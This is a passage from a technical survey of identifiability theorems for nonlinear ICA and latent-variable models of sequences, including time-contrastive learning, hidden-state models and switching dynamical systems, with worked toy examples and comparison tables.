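In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what the data still determine when the pattern is not varied enough to separate every factor. Suppose someone moves the panels so that microphones 1 and 2 each pick up Ann and Ben, while microphone 3 picks up all three speakers. Ann and Ben now affect the same microphones, so the pattern cannot separate them.

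The paper's main theorem applies to any two groups of observations. Factors that affect both groups do not mix with factors that affect only one, and factors that affect only the first group do not mix with those that affect only the second. Comparing microphones 1 and 3 therefore gives block identifiability, with Ann and Ben in one block and Cara in another. A second theorem shows that the table of dependencies can be recovered, up to the names of the factors.

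If the comparisons isolate every factor, as in the original arrangement of the panels, the model is identified component by component. Patterns that meet the condition of Zheng, Ng and Zhang achieve this, but so do others, including some in which almost every observation depends on almost every factor. In simulations, the learned factors separated as the theorems predict, with full recovery only when the pattern was varied enough.

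These theorems require training to favour models with few dependencies, but they do not require independent factors or a sparse true model. They again assume that effects do not cancel, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. With three microphones and three speakers, a model could use the three recordings themselves as its factors and fit perfectly with three dependencies, while the true model has seven. Only the assumption about cancellation excludes this useless solution, although a prior that favours independent factors, as in many VAEs, would also discourage it.

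### Testing the restrictions

Data can sometimes show that a restriction is false. If no model with the required mixing function and independent factors fits the data, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. An exact isometry also makes the set of possible pictures intrinsically flat, like the rolled sheet of paper. Evidence of curvature would therefore rule out an exact isometry, as it does for the pictures of squares with varying sizes.

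A good fit is much weaker evidence, because a wrong model may satisfy the same restriction. Researchers can compute the Jacobian of a learned decoder and check whether its columns are perpendicular, its entries are sparse or its distortion is low. But training may have imposed these properties on the decoder whether or not the true mixing function has them.

Nelson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which they trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits, with different limits on the distortion of the decoder. Lower distortion made each pair's codes agree more closely but worsened the reconstructions. The closer agreement is evidence only of statistical identifiability, because the theorem about the true factors requires perfect reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the bi-Lipschitz assumption is difficult to test.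 *Diverse Dictionary Learning* likewise argues that researchers can rarely verify the assumptions behind identifiability theorems, and that most guarantees fail under even mild violations.

Knowledge from outside the data set can help. An engineer who knows where the panels stand can fill in most of the table of dependencies, and a biologist may know which processes involve a gene. The most direct test would be to ask the speakers to talk one at a time and see which microphones pick up each one. But this is an intervention, and anyone who can do it could use the recordings to identify the speakers without restricting the mixing function.

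## Theorems for sequences: temporal dependence and changing statistics

A long recording of the party may already contain something close to that experiment, because people take turns. Ann tells a story while Ben and Cara mostly listen, and later Ben does most of the talking. An analyst who keeps the recording in time order can use these changes to separate the speakers.

Suppose a camera films the toy car. Position z₁ and colour z₂ vary independently, and at any one moment each has a standard normal distribution. Position drifts slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames, while colour changes faster, with a correlation of 0.5. If someone shuffles the frames, the film becomes a set of unlabelled pictures, and the rotated factors

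w₁ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ and w₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

explain it as well as the true ones. With the frames in order, they don't. Within a frame, w₁ and w₂ are still uncorrelated, but the covariance between w₁ in one frame and w₂ in the next is 0.48 × 0.9 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.19. A model whose factors are independent at all times cannot reproduce this, so the film rules out the rotation.

Temporal order does not always make the factors recoverable. If position and colour had the same autocorrelation, the covariance would be 0 and the rotation could not be detected. Schell and Oberhauser (2021), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals*, name two extremes at which recovery fails: factors that never change, and factors that can follow only one possible course, for which assuming independence adds no information.

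### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, gave the first rigorous identifiability proof for ICA with a general nonlinear mixing function. They assume that the factors are independent and that their distributions change over time.

1. Cut the series into segments, for example of equal length, and label each observation with the number of its segment.
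2. Train a neural network to name the segment from a single observation. The last hidden layer returns as many features as there are factors, and a linear classifier uses them to compute the log odds of each segment.
3. Apply linear ICA to the features.

With unlimited data, equally long segments and a flexible network, the network's log odds of segment τ against segment 1 equal log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x). The mixing function's effect on volume is the same in both terms, so it cancels, as in the later theorem for auxiliary variables.

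The table shows the result for a film with three segments, in which position and colour are normally distributed with mean 0 and only their variances change from segment to segment.

| Segment | Variance of position | Variance of colour | Log odds against segment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | ⅜z₁² − 0.69 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | ⅜z₁² + ⅜z₂² − 1.39 |

A frame with z = (2, 1) has log odds of 0.81 for segment 2 and 0.49 for segment 3. Anyone who knew the variances could use these two numbers to calculate that z₁² = 4 and z₂² = 1. The network is not given the variances, but its two features must reproduce both columns of log odds through linear formulas, so each feature is a linear combination of z₁² and z₂², plus a constant. Within a segment, the two squares are independent, and they are not Gaussian because a square cannot be negative. Linear ICA can therefore separate them.

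As with the photographer's rooms, the variances must change in sufficiently different ways, and n factors require at least n + 1 segments.

The squares do not show whether the car is on the left or the right. Hyvärinen and Morioka recover the sign using the invertibility of the mixing function, which ensures that the frames with z₁ = 0 divide all other frames into two halves. Assigning plus to one half and minus to the other restores the position, up to a reflection and a rescaling. They warn that this step may be very difficult in practice.

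Factors whose distributions never change do not affect the log odds, so the method can still recover the changing factors when there are fewer features than factors. This is useful if the constant factors are a nuisance, but an analyst interested in them will learn nothing about them from the method.

### Permutation-contrastive learning

Many time series can't be divided into segments with different statistics. For these, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, used the dependence between nearby moments. They trained a network to distinguish real pairs of consecutive observations from pairs in which the second observation came from a random time. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner later generalised this method to real and shuffled pairs of an observation and some other variable, such as a picture and its room. In the 2017 method, the other variable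 is the previous observation.

The best classifier's log odds are a sum with one term per factor. Each term compares the joint density of the factor's consecutive values, a and b, with the product of their separate densities. The theorem depends on the second derivative

D(a, b) = ∂² log p(a, b) / ∂a ∂b,

which measures how strongly the two values depend on each other near (a, b). It makes two requirements of every factor:

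- D must differ from zero almost everywhere, so that consecutive values are dependent throughout the factor's range.
- D must not have the form c·α(a)·α(b), for any constant c and function α.

The classifier then recovers the factors up to order and a one-variable transformation of each.

The second requirement excludes Gaussian processes. For a standard normal factor with autocorrelation ρ, D equals ρ/(1 − ρ²) everywhere, which is 4.7 for the car's position and 0.67 for its colour. The requirement also excludes any factor that a one-variable transformation turns into a Gaussian process. An autoregressive factor with non-Gaussian noise usually passes, because its D depends on how far b lies from its predicted value.

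To see why constant values are a problem, let J(a) be the Jacobian, at the factor values a, of the map from the true factors to the learned ones. A perfect fit implies

J(a)ᵀ Q(a, b) J(b) = D(a, b),

where D and Q are diagonal matrices that hold the second derivatives for the true and the learned factors. If D is constant, many matrices J that mix the factors satisfy this equation. If D varies enough, only those that pair each learned factor with one true factor do.

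For Gaussian factors, the classifier still undoes the nonlinear part of the mixing and leaves a linear mixture. We can then recover the remaining rotation from the covariance between frames, as in the film of the car, if the factors' autocorrelations differ.

Schell and Oberhauser proved that the 2017 theorem is false as originally stated. Its second requirement excluded a factor only if D had the forbidden form across the factor's whole range, so a factor could pass even if D had that form on part of the range. The theorem holds if D does not have that form on any open region.

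They also extended the result to Gaussian processes by comparing more than one time lag. Suppose the autocorrelations of position and colour fall to 0.81 and 0.25 after two frames. D is then 2.4 for position and 0.27 for colour, or 0.50 and 0.40 times their values after one frame. Because these ratios differ, the film determines both factors, up to order and rescaling, for any smooth invertible mixing function. Exceptions require a coincidence between the autocorrelations. The learner must find a transformation that makes the factors independent across all pairs of times, not only within each frame.

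### Hidden states

Time-contrastive learning requires the researcher to choose the segments, and real changes rarely fall on the chosen boundaries. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä and Hyvärinen, 2020) instead infers the changes from the data. In its model, a hidden state, such as who is telling a story, determines the distribution of every factor and changes over time with fixed probabilities.

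Their proof begins with an earlier theorem by Gassiat and colleagues on hidden Markov models, which shows that the joint distribution of three consecutive observations determines the transition probabilities and the distribution of observations in each state, up to the names of the states. The three observations are independent given the middle state, so the frames on either side provide separate evidence about that state. The theorem requires a known number of states, a transition matrix of full rank and linearly independent observation distributions across states. If each state were drawn independently of the last, all the rows of the matrix would be equal and the neighbouring frames would provide no information about the middle state.

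The states can then serve the same purpose as the photographer's rooms. Two normal factors with changing means and variances again require five states, and the data determine the factors up to order, scale and shift. Kivva and colleagues also proved identifiability without labels, but only for piecewise affine mixing functions. Here the order of the frames makes that restriction unnecessary.

Hälvä and Hyvärinen compared time-contrastive learning with a hidden Markov model in a simulation with five factors and a hidden state that changed about once every 100 steps. Time-contrastive learning recovered the factors less accurately than the hidden Markov model. It worked best with segments of 500 steps, each of which would have covered about five changes of state.

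### Noise of unknown distribution

The theorem for the identifiable VAE allows measurement noise only if its distribution is known. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, removed this requirement for sequences. In their model,

xₜ = f(zₜ) + εₜ,

the noise ε can have any distribution but must be independent of the factors and from one time to the next. Noise of this kind adds nothing to the covariance between two frames, so whatever the frames share must come from the signal f(z).

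Their first theorem shows that the data determine the distributions of the signal and the noise separately, apart from a constant shift, under three conditions:

- The tails of the signal must fall faster than exp(−t^1.5), roughly speaking. Normal tails qualify, but exponential ones don't.
- The signal at one time must depend sufficiently on the signal at another.
- No projection of the signal onto a line may contain an independent Gaussian part, which could equally well belong to the noise. Signals in a bounded region, such as pixel brightness, satisfy this condition.

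A second theorem shows that the noise-free distribution determines the mixing function, up to the order of the factors and a one-variable transformation of each. Its conditions are close to those of the corrected 2017 theorem, but it also covers dependence across space and allows more observed variables than factors.

In this framework, each factor has its own hidden state. Two states per factor are enough if the transition matrix is invertible and the factor's densities in the two states are not proportional on any interval. But the factors must be independent overall, not just within each state. Hälvä and colleagues say it is difficult to judge whether this assumption is realistic. It probably isn't at the party, since Ben tends to be quiet when Ann is talking.

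### Sparse changes

In many films, most things stay almost still from one frame to the next and a few change a lot. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, proved that this pattern can identify the factors. They assume that the factors start from independent standard normal distributions and that the density of a change Δ is proportional to

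exp(−λ Σᵢ |Δᵢ|^α), with α < 2.

Smaller values of α mean sparser changes. The case α = 2 is normal, and α = 1 is the Laplace distribution.

Suppose the car moves by 1 and its colour stays the same, so Δ = (1, 0). The rotated factors change by (0.8, 0.6). With α = 2, the sum is 1 for both the true and the rotated factors, so the rotation goes undetected. With α = 1, the sum is 1 for the true factors and 1.4 for the rotated ones, so the rotated model gives this change the wrong probability. The proof shows that a map between two perfectly fitted models must preserve both the distance of every point from the origin and the sum for every pair of points. Only reordering and sign flips do this, so even the scale of the factors is determined.

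This theorem does not require any factor to stay exactly constant, unlike the theorem of Locatello, Poole and colleagues for paired pictures. Its main weakness is that the learned model must have the correct values of λ and α, and that these must be the same for all factors.

Klindt and colleagues measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in YouTube videos and driving footage. The changes were very sparse, with α near 0.5, which supports the assumption of sparsity. But they violated the assumption of independence, since an object that moves often changes its apparent size as well.

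### Factors that influence one another

So far the factors have followed separate courses. But if the heat-sensitive paint takes one frame to react to the fan, the car's position in one frame affects its colour in the next. Several theorems allow such influences by requiring independence only given the previous frame. For K factors, the model is

zₖ,ₜ = fₖ(zₜ₋₁, sₖ,ₜ), for k = 1, …, K,

where each noise term sₖ,ₜ affects one factor and is independent of the others.

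LEAP, a method from Yao and colleagues (2022), uses changes in the noise distribution between known regimes. Its theorem, as restated in *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024), requires the regimes to change certain derivatives of the factors' log densities in 2K linearly independent ways, much as in the theorem for shuffled pairs. The data then determine the factors up to their order and a one-variable transformation of each.

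*Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (TDRL, 2022) also covers dynamics that never change, using the previous factor values in place of the regime. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the condition again requires linear independence, now between vectors of derivatives with respect to the previous values. The past must therefore influence the factors in a sufficiently complicated way. Linear dynamics with normal noise of constant variance do not meet the condition, because the higher derivatives are zero. TDRL can also use changes in the dynamics between contexts.

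Once the factors are known, the causal links between them are easy to find. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity* (2023) explains that conditional independence determines all the links from one time to the next if the model includes every common cause. For example, to find out whether position affects colour, an analyst can test whether colour depends on the previous position among frames with the same previous colour. Transforming each factor separately does not change the result, and the direction of each link is known because causes come before their effects. This is much simpler than for static data, where recovering the graph usually required interventions.

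Records of interventions can replace some of the conditions on the dynamics. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) assumes a log of which factors someone intervened on at each time, but not of the values they received. The log might record that someone repainted the car before frame 40. A factor may consist of several numbers, and the theorem guarantees recovery of only the part that the intervention affects. If the recorded interventions only ever push the car sideways, its distance from the camera may be encoded in another block. The targets must also vary separately, because if every repainting coincides with a push, colour and position can't be distinguished from the log.

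Another approach assumes that each factor has few causes. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, train a model to use as few links as possible between consecutive times. In the original film, position and colour each depend only on their own past, which makes two links. Each rotated factor depends on the past of both rotated factors, with a coefficient of 0.19 for the other factor, which makes four links. A preference for fewer links therefore selects the true factors. In more complicated graphs, the pattern of links must be varied enough to single out each factor, like the pattern of microphones and speakers in the static theorems. Recorded actions can contribute to this pattern. Sparsity does not help if every factor influences every other.

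### Factors that are only sometimes active

The theorems for interacting factors generally assume that every factor is active at every moment. But in a factory, a machine may contribute to a product at one stage and stand idle at the next. *Identification of Intermittent Temporal Latent Process* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) allows an unknown set of factors to be inactive at each time step. An inactive factor does not depend on the previous state and affects neither the current observation nor the next state. The colour of a car that passes behind a screen is not inactive in this sense, because it persists while the car is hidden.

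Their first theorem separates the active factors from the inactive ones, giving block identifiability. It requires the second derivatives of the log transition density to vary enough, and the learned model to use no more active factors than the true model. If the factors are also independent given the previous state, a second theorem recovers each active factor up to order and a one-variable transformation. This second result requires no record of regimes and holds whether or not the active set changes.

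The paper assumes an injective mixing function, but an inactive factor does not affect the frame and so cannot be recovered from it. The assumption therefore makes sense only for the active factors, and the component-wise result covers only those.

### Influence within a single frame

Whether position and colour are independent given the previous frame depends on how often the camera takes a picture. If the paint reacts to a change in position within a second and the camera takes one picture a minute, the two remain dependent given the previous frame. A model could then use the independent noise terms as its factors and move the causal link between position and colour into the mixing function, as with static data.

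*On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case without interventions. It requires sparse links within and between frames, and enough variation in the dynamics over several consecutive time steps. The result depends more on sparsity than the theorems with delayed influence do, because conditional independence can no longer be used to separate the factors. Where a faster camera is available, using it would be safer than relying on these assumptions.

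### Recovering the transition function

A forecaster or a robot may need the rule for how the state changes as well as the state itself. Hızlı and colleagues point out that LEAP and TDRL compute the noise from the past and present states. The nonlinear models in these two methods cannot generate the next state.

The theorem of Hızlı and colleagues recovers the functions fₖ and the noise, up to order and one-variable transformations of the noise and the states. It adds two main conditions to those of LEAP:

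- The previous state and the noise together determine the new state, and the two states together determine the noise.
- The distribution of the noise varies enough with an auxiliary variable. This can be a known regime, such as the weather in which a drone flies, or the previous value of the noise, as when the wind changes gradually.

Forecasting more frames under the same conditions doesn't require identifiability, because any two models with the same distribution of whole sequences make the same forecasts. Knowing f is useful when part of the system changes. For example, if the drone flies into stronger wind, a model that separates the wind from the drone's own dynamics could keep f and learn only a new distribution for the noise. This theorem doesn't establish whether f remains accurate for states outside the training data.

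The table compares the main results. All of them allow a general nonlinear mixing function, subject to conditions such as smoothness and invertibility. "Rescaling" in the table may be nonlinear.

| Result | Main assumption | Information used | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016 | Independent factors with changing distributions | Known segments | Linear mixture of the factors' statistics; order and rescaling after ICA if only the variances of normal factors change |
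| Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2017, corrected | Independent, stationary, non-Gaussian factors | Consecutive observations | Order and rescaling |
| Schell and Oberhauser | Independent factors, including most Gaussian processes | Several time lags | Order and rescaling |
| Hälvä and Hyvärinen | Normal factors, independent given a shared hidden state | Three consecutive observations | Order, scale and shift |
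| Hälvä and colleagues | Independent factors with additive noise of unknown distribution | Dependence over time or space | Order and rescaling |
| Klindt and colleagues | Independent factors with sparse changes of known shape and rate | Consecutive observations | Order and sign |
| LEAP | No influence within a frame | Known regimes that change the noise | Order and rescaling |
| TDRL, fixed dynamics | No influence within a frame | Varied effects of the previous state | Order and rescaling |
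| Lippe and colleagues | No influence within a frame | Record of intervention targets | Mixing within the part of each factor that interventions affect |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | Few links, in a varied pattern | Previous state or recorded actions | Order and rescaling |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | Some factors inactive; no influence within a frame | Varied effects of the previous state | Order and rescaling of the active factors |
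| Li, Shen and colleagues | Sparse links within and between frames | Several consecutive observations | Order and rescaling |
| Hızlı and colleagues | One independent noise term per factor | Known regimes or autocorrelated noise | Order and rescaling of states and noise, with the transition function expressed in those units |

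## Theorems for sequences: dynamics that switch between regimes

A camera films a ball moving inside a square box. The ball always travels in one of four diagonal directions and changes direction when it hits a wall. The factors are the ball's horizontal and vertical positions. Its direction is a regime, a discrete hidden state that determines how the position changes from one frame to the next.

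The hidden Markov model of Hälvä and Hyvärinen cannot describe this film, because its factors depend on the past only through the hidden state. The ball's next position depends on its direction and also on where it is now. A *Markov switching model* allows both. If sₜ is the regime at time t, the density of a sequence of positions is

p(z₁, …, z_T) = Σ p(s₁, …, s_T) p(z₁ | s₁) ∏ₜ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, sₜ),

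where the sum covers every possible sequence of regimes and the product starts at t = 2. For the ball, regime k could be

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + vₖ + noise,

with a velocity vₖ of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1). A *switching dynamical system* adds a mixing function f that turns each position into a frame. To identify it, we have to recover the positions, the motion in each regime and the rule for switching between regimes.

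### A mixture of trajectories

*On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023) proves that these systems are identifiable when the mixing function is piecewise linear. Each regime's transitions must be normally distributed, but their mean and covariance can be nonlinear functions of the previous factors. The regimes can follow one another in any way that does not depend on the factors.

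1. **List the trajectories.** With K regimes and T frames there are K^T sequences of regimes, or 81 for three regimes and four frames. Each sequence, such as (1, 2, 2, 3), gives one density for the whole trajectory. The model is a mixture of these 81 densities.
2. **Reduce the problem to linear independence.** A theorem from 1968 by Yakowitz and Spragins shows that a finite mixture determines its components and their weights exactly when the possible component densities are linearly independent. Uniform densities are not, since an equal mixture of the uniform distributions on 0 to 1 and on 1 to 2 is the uniform distribution on 0 to 2. Normal densities with different means or covariances are.
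3. **Prove independence for two frames.** Suppose Σ γₐᵦ pₐ(z₁) pᵦ(z₂ | z₁) = 0 for all z₁ and z₂. For a fixed z₁, this is a combination of normal densities for z₂, in which density b has the coefficient Σₐ γₐᵦ pₐ(z₁). Unless two regimes happen to make the same prediction from z₁, every coefficient must be zero. This holds for almost every z₁, and the starting densities pₐ are themselves linearly independent, so every γₐᵦ is zero.
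4. **Extend the result over time.** Treat the trajectory up to frame t − 1 as the starting density and add frame t in the same way.
5. **Match the regimes.** Two models with the same distribution must now have the same trajectories with the same weights. A regime must also keep its name over time. The sequence (1, 2, 3, 2) cannot correspond to (3, 1, 2, 3), because only the first has the same regime in frames 2 and 4. The data therefore determine the number of regimes and the dynamics of each, up to their names. If the regimes follow a Markov chain, the data also determine its transition probabilities.
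6. **Add the mixing function.** The argument of Kivva and colleagues for weakly injective, piecewise affine mixing functions carries over, because an affine map turns one Markov switching model with normal transitions into another. The two models' factors must therefore have the same distribution up to an affine map, which is the same in every frame.

If f is also continuous and injective, both f and the factors behind each frame are identified up to an affine map. A learned model might then give the ball's position as (2z₁ + z₂ + 1, z₁ + z₂). The square box becomes a parallelogram, and the four velocities become (3, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−3, −2). The model still has four constant velocities and assigns the right direction to each stretch of motion, but neither coordinate is the ball's height.

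### What the assumptions exclude

The proof needs two assumptions about the regimes. The first, *unique indexing*, requires any two regimes to predict different distributions from at least one previous state. If the ball can move up and to the right either by itself or because a draught pushes it, and the motion is identical, the two causes cannot be told apart from the data. Each regime must also have its own distribution of starting positions in the first frame. This requirement fails if the ball is equally likely to start anywhere, whatever its direction.

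The second assumption is that the mean and covariance of each regime are *analytic* functions of the previous factors, meaning that each function equals a convergent power series near every point. Two analytic functions that agree on an open region agree everywhere. Different regimes can therefore have the same mean and covariance only on a set of measure zero, as step 3 requires.

Without the assumption that the means are analytic, two different models can produce the same data. Suppose a single factor has mean |z| in one regime and −|z| in the other, where z is its previous value, and a fair coin chooses the regime at each step. A model with means z and −z produces exactly the same data, because in both models the next value is centred on z or −z with equal probability. The assumption excludes the first model because |z| has a kink at zero and so is not analytic.

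To satisfy the two assumptions about functions, the mixing function can use a neural network with ReLU units, which make it piecewise linear. The transition functions need networks with smooth units such as Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU. The theorem identifies the functions that these networks compute but not their weights.

### Dependence on several earlier frames

Many movements depend on more than the last position. A ball that keeps its current velocity has a mean next position of 2zₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₂, so a single regime that uses two earlier frames could cover all four directions. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) extended the result for Markov switching models to any fixed number M of earlier frames.

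They count the starting distributions separately from the regimes, so the ball can now start the same way whatever its direction. With K₀ starting distributions, K regimes and T frames, there are K₀K^(T−M) trajectories. For example, one starting distribution, three regimes, four frames and M = 2 give 1 × 3² = 9 trajectories.

The hard part is extending the proof over time. With M = 3, the value z₃ appears in the density of the first three frames and again in the predictions for frames 4, 5 and 6, so fixing one shared value no longer separates the start of a trajectory from its continuation. The proof therefore groups the frames into blocks of M and treats p(z₄, z₅, z₆ | z₁, z₂, z₃) as a single transition, so that only neighbouring blocks overlap. One induction shows that the products inside a block are linearly independent, and a second extends this to more frames. The regimes' predictions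 must now differ almost everywhere, not just in one region, which analytic functions already guarantee.

The same paper gives conditions for recovering the factors of a switching dynamical system up to order and scale, along with a separate causal graph for each regime. The conditions restrict the noise in the dynamics and the form of the model's functions, but they don't require labels or knowing the number of regimes.

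### Switches that depend on the factors

Neither theorem fully covers the bouncing ball, because its switches depend on its position. The ball changes direction when it reaches a wall. In a *recurrent* switching model, the probability of moving from regime j to regime k is a function Qⱼₖ(zₜ₋₁) of the previous factors.

Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, proved identifiability for such models when the mixing function is any smooth invertible map. In their model,

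xₜ = f(zₜ, εₜ),

where εₜ is fresh normal noise in every frame. An invertible map needs as many inputs as outputs, and the noise supplies the missing inputs. A colour frame of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so a ball with two factors leaves 3,070 for the noise. Each regime again has normal transitions with an analytic mean, but its covariance must now be constant and diagonal, so the factors have independent noise.

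The proof starts from four films that end with the same frame, which shows the ball in the middle of the box. In each film, the ball arrived from a different corner. Only the earlier frames show where it will go next.

1. **Compare the predictions.** The distribution of the next frame is a mixture with one component per regime. The components depend only on the last frame, so they are the same for all four films, but the weights differ. If each film makes a different regime more likely than not, and regimes tend to persist, the matrix of weights is invertible. Two models that make the same predictions must then have components that are linear combinations of each other.
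2. **Match the components.** Suppose one component of the first model were an equal mixture of two components of the second. Expressing the second model's components in terms of the first's would then require a negative coefficient. The covariance condition described below rules out negative coefficients in both directions. Since the coefficients in each combination add up to 1, every component must equal exactly one component of the other model.
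3. **Show that the remaining map is affine.** Let ψ take the first model's factors to the second's. For a matched pair of regimes, take the log density of the next factors z₊ given the current factors z, and differentiate it once with respect to each. The effect of ψ on volume disappears, leaving

Σ⁻¹ Jₘ(z) = J_ψ(z₊)ᵀ Σ′⁻¹ Jₘ′(ψ(z)) J_ψ(z).

Here Σ is the regime's covariance, Jₘ is the Jacobian of its mean function, J_ψ is the Jacobian of ψ, and primes mark the second model. The left side does not depend on z₊, so J_ψ(z₊) is constant and ψ is affine.

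The third step requires at least one regime whose mean function has an invertible Jacobian somewhere. The ball meets this condition because a small change in its current position produces an equal change in its expected next position. The step also gives the number of factors, which is the largest rank that the matrix of derivatives reaches, since fresh noise has no effect on the next frame.

The number of regimes must be known unless the switching probabilities are analytic, in which case it follows from the data. Recovering these probabilities also requires them to be analytic, because the proof finds them near one point and extends them from there. If a wall reverses the ball at an exact position, the probabilities jump there and so are not analytic. The theorem can still recover the ball's positions and velocities up to an affine map if we know that there are four regimes, but it does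 not guarantee recovery of the switching rule everywhere. It would cover a probability that rises steeply near the wall but remains analytic.

### Sticky switching and transition separation

Two conditions ensure that suitable histories exist. The first, *sticky switching*, requires that in some region of the factor space, every regime continues with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is below ½. In the middle of the box, ε is almost zero.

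*Transition separation* requires a history for each regime, all ending at the same point, in which every step is clearly more probable under that regime than under any other. The margin ℓ is the log of the ratio between the density under the right regime and the highest density under a wrong one. It must exceed log[(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)]. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.20, so each step must be at least 1.22 times as probable under the right regime. If all regimes have the same noise variance σ² and the history follows the regime's mean exactly, the margin is

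ℓ = d²/(2σ²),

where d is the distance to the nearest mean of another regime. For the ball, d is 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a margin of 8.

Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues illustrate the condition with one factor, three regimes and a noise variance of 0.1. The means are

mₖ(z) = cos(z + π(k − 1)/2), for k = 1, 2, 3.

The three regimes reach the common endpoint 1 from the previous values 0, −π/2 and π. At each of these values, the nearest mean of another regime is 0, so the margin is 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5, and the step is about 148 times as probable under the right regime as under that other regime. If all three regimes were equally likely at the start, one such step makes the right one more likely than not for any ε below ½.

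The endpoint 0.5 is less informative. The second regime can reach it from −π/6, where the first regime has a mean of 0.87, but the margin there is only 0.67. One step is not enough even if the regimes never switch, because a single step would need a margin above log 2 = 0.69.

A longer history can make up for a small margin. Let R be the odds against the right regime. The paper's bound on how they change from one step to the next is

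Rₜ ≤ e^(−ℓ) (Rₜ₋₁ + ε)/(1 − ε).

With three equally likely regimes, the odds R start at 2. If every step has a margin of 0.67 and ε is 0.1, R falls to at most 1.19 after one step and 0.74 after two, so the right regime is more likely than not after two steps. The theorem needs only one suitable endpoint, so the endpoint 1 is enough for the cosine model despite the weak separation at 0.5.

### Covariance separation

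The second step of the proof relies on a condition on the noise. Each regime must have a group of factors in which its noise variance is at least as large as in any other regime. If some other regimes have the same variances throughout that group, the regime's mean must lie outside the convex hull of their means (the smallest convex region that contains them) for all values of the previous factors.

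This excludes negative coefficients. As the next position moves further out in a suitable direction, the density with the largest variance, or with the mean furthest in that direction, eventually exceeds all the others by an arbitrarily large factor. In the limit, only that density's term in the linear combination matters. Its coefficient equals the limit of a ratio of two positive densities, so it cannot be negative.

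All four regimes of the ball have the same variance, so their means must meet the convex-hull condition. They meet it because the four expected positions are the corners of a square, and no corner lies within the triangle formed by the other three. A fifth regime in which the ball stands still, with the same noise, would violate the condition because its mean would be at the centre of the square. This restriction is serious for real data, where an intermediate or resting regime is quite plausible.

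### From affine to component-wise recovery

The remaining affine map can still mix the factors. As in the theorem of Kivva and colleagues, differences in noise variance can remove this ambiguity. Their condition requires a single pair of regimes between which every factor's variance changes by a different ratio. With many factors, some of these ratios are likely to be close together. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues require only that, for any two factors, at least one pair of regimes gives them different ratios.

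The table shows an example with three factors, such as the ball's horizontal position, height and brightness.

| | Horizontal position | Height | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in regime 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation in regime 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation in regime 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio of regime 1 to regime 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ratio of regime 2 to regime 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
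| Ratio of regime 1 to regime 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No single pair of regimes gives three different ratios. Comparing regimes 1 and 2 separates brightness from horizontal position and height but leaves those two mixed. Comparing regimes 2 and 3 separates height from the other two factors. Together, the comparisons identify all three factors up to order, scale and shift.

The original ball has the same noise in every direction of travel, so all its ratios are 1. Its position remains identified only up to an affine map.

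### Restricting the mixing function or the dynamics

Shuffling the frames turns a switching model into an ordinary mixture model. A general invertible mixing function can then create or remove clusters, so even the number of clusters is undetermined. Identifiability has to come from a restriction on the mixing function or from the dynamics.

The theorem for piecewise linear mixing makes only weak assumptions about the dynamics and allows f to lose some information. If a screen sometimes hides the ball completely, many positions produce the same empty picture, but this single picture has measure zero among all those that f can produce. We can still recover the distribution of trajectories up to an affine map, though not the ball's position while it is hidden. However, like the static theorem of Kivva and colleagues, this one requires f to be exactly piecewise linear.

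The recurrent theorem avoids this weakness because it allows any smooth invertible mixing function, but it requires persistent, well-separated regimes with suitable noise, and it does not cover the screen. Which theorem is more useful depends on what the researcher knows. An engineer may have good reason to believe that a machine has a few distinct operating modes, but hardly anyone knows whether a camera's mixing function is piecewise linear. For films of people or animals, both sets of assumptions are hard to check.

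Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues compare their result with six earlier ones, including three for methods not described so far. NCTRL comes from *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity*. CtrlNS (Song and colleagues, 2024) lets the regime depend directly on the observations and assumes a known number of regimes. SDCI (2025) recovers causal graphs between observed variables. The table shortens their comparison.

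| Method | Mixing function | Switches depend on | Nonlinear dynamics | Finds number of regimes | Recovers factors, dynamics and switching | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hälvä and Hyvärinen | Invertible | Previous regime | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hälvä and colleagues | Invertible | Previous regime | No | No | No | No |
| NCTRL | Normality assumed for observations | Previous regime | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
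| Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li | Piecewise linear | Previous regime | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
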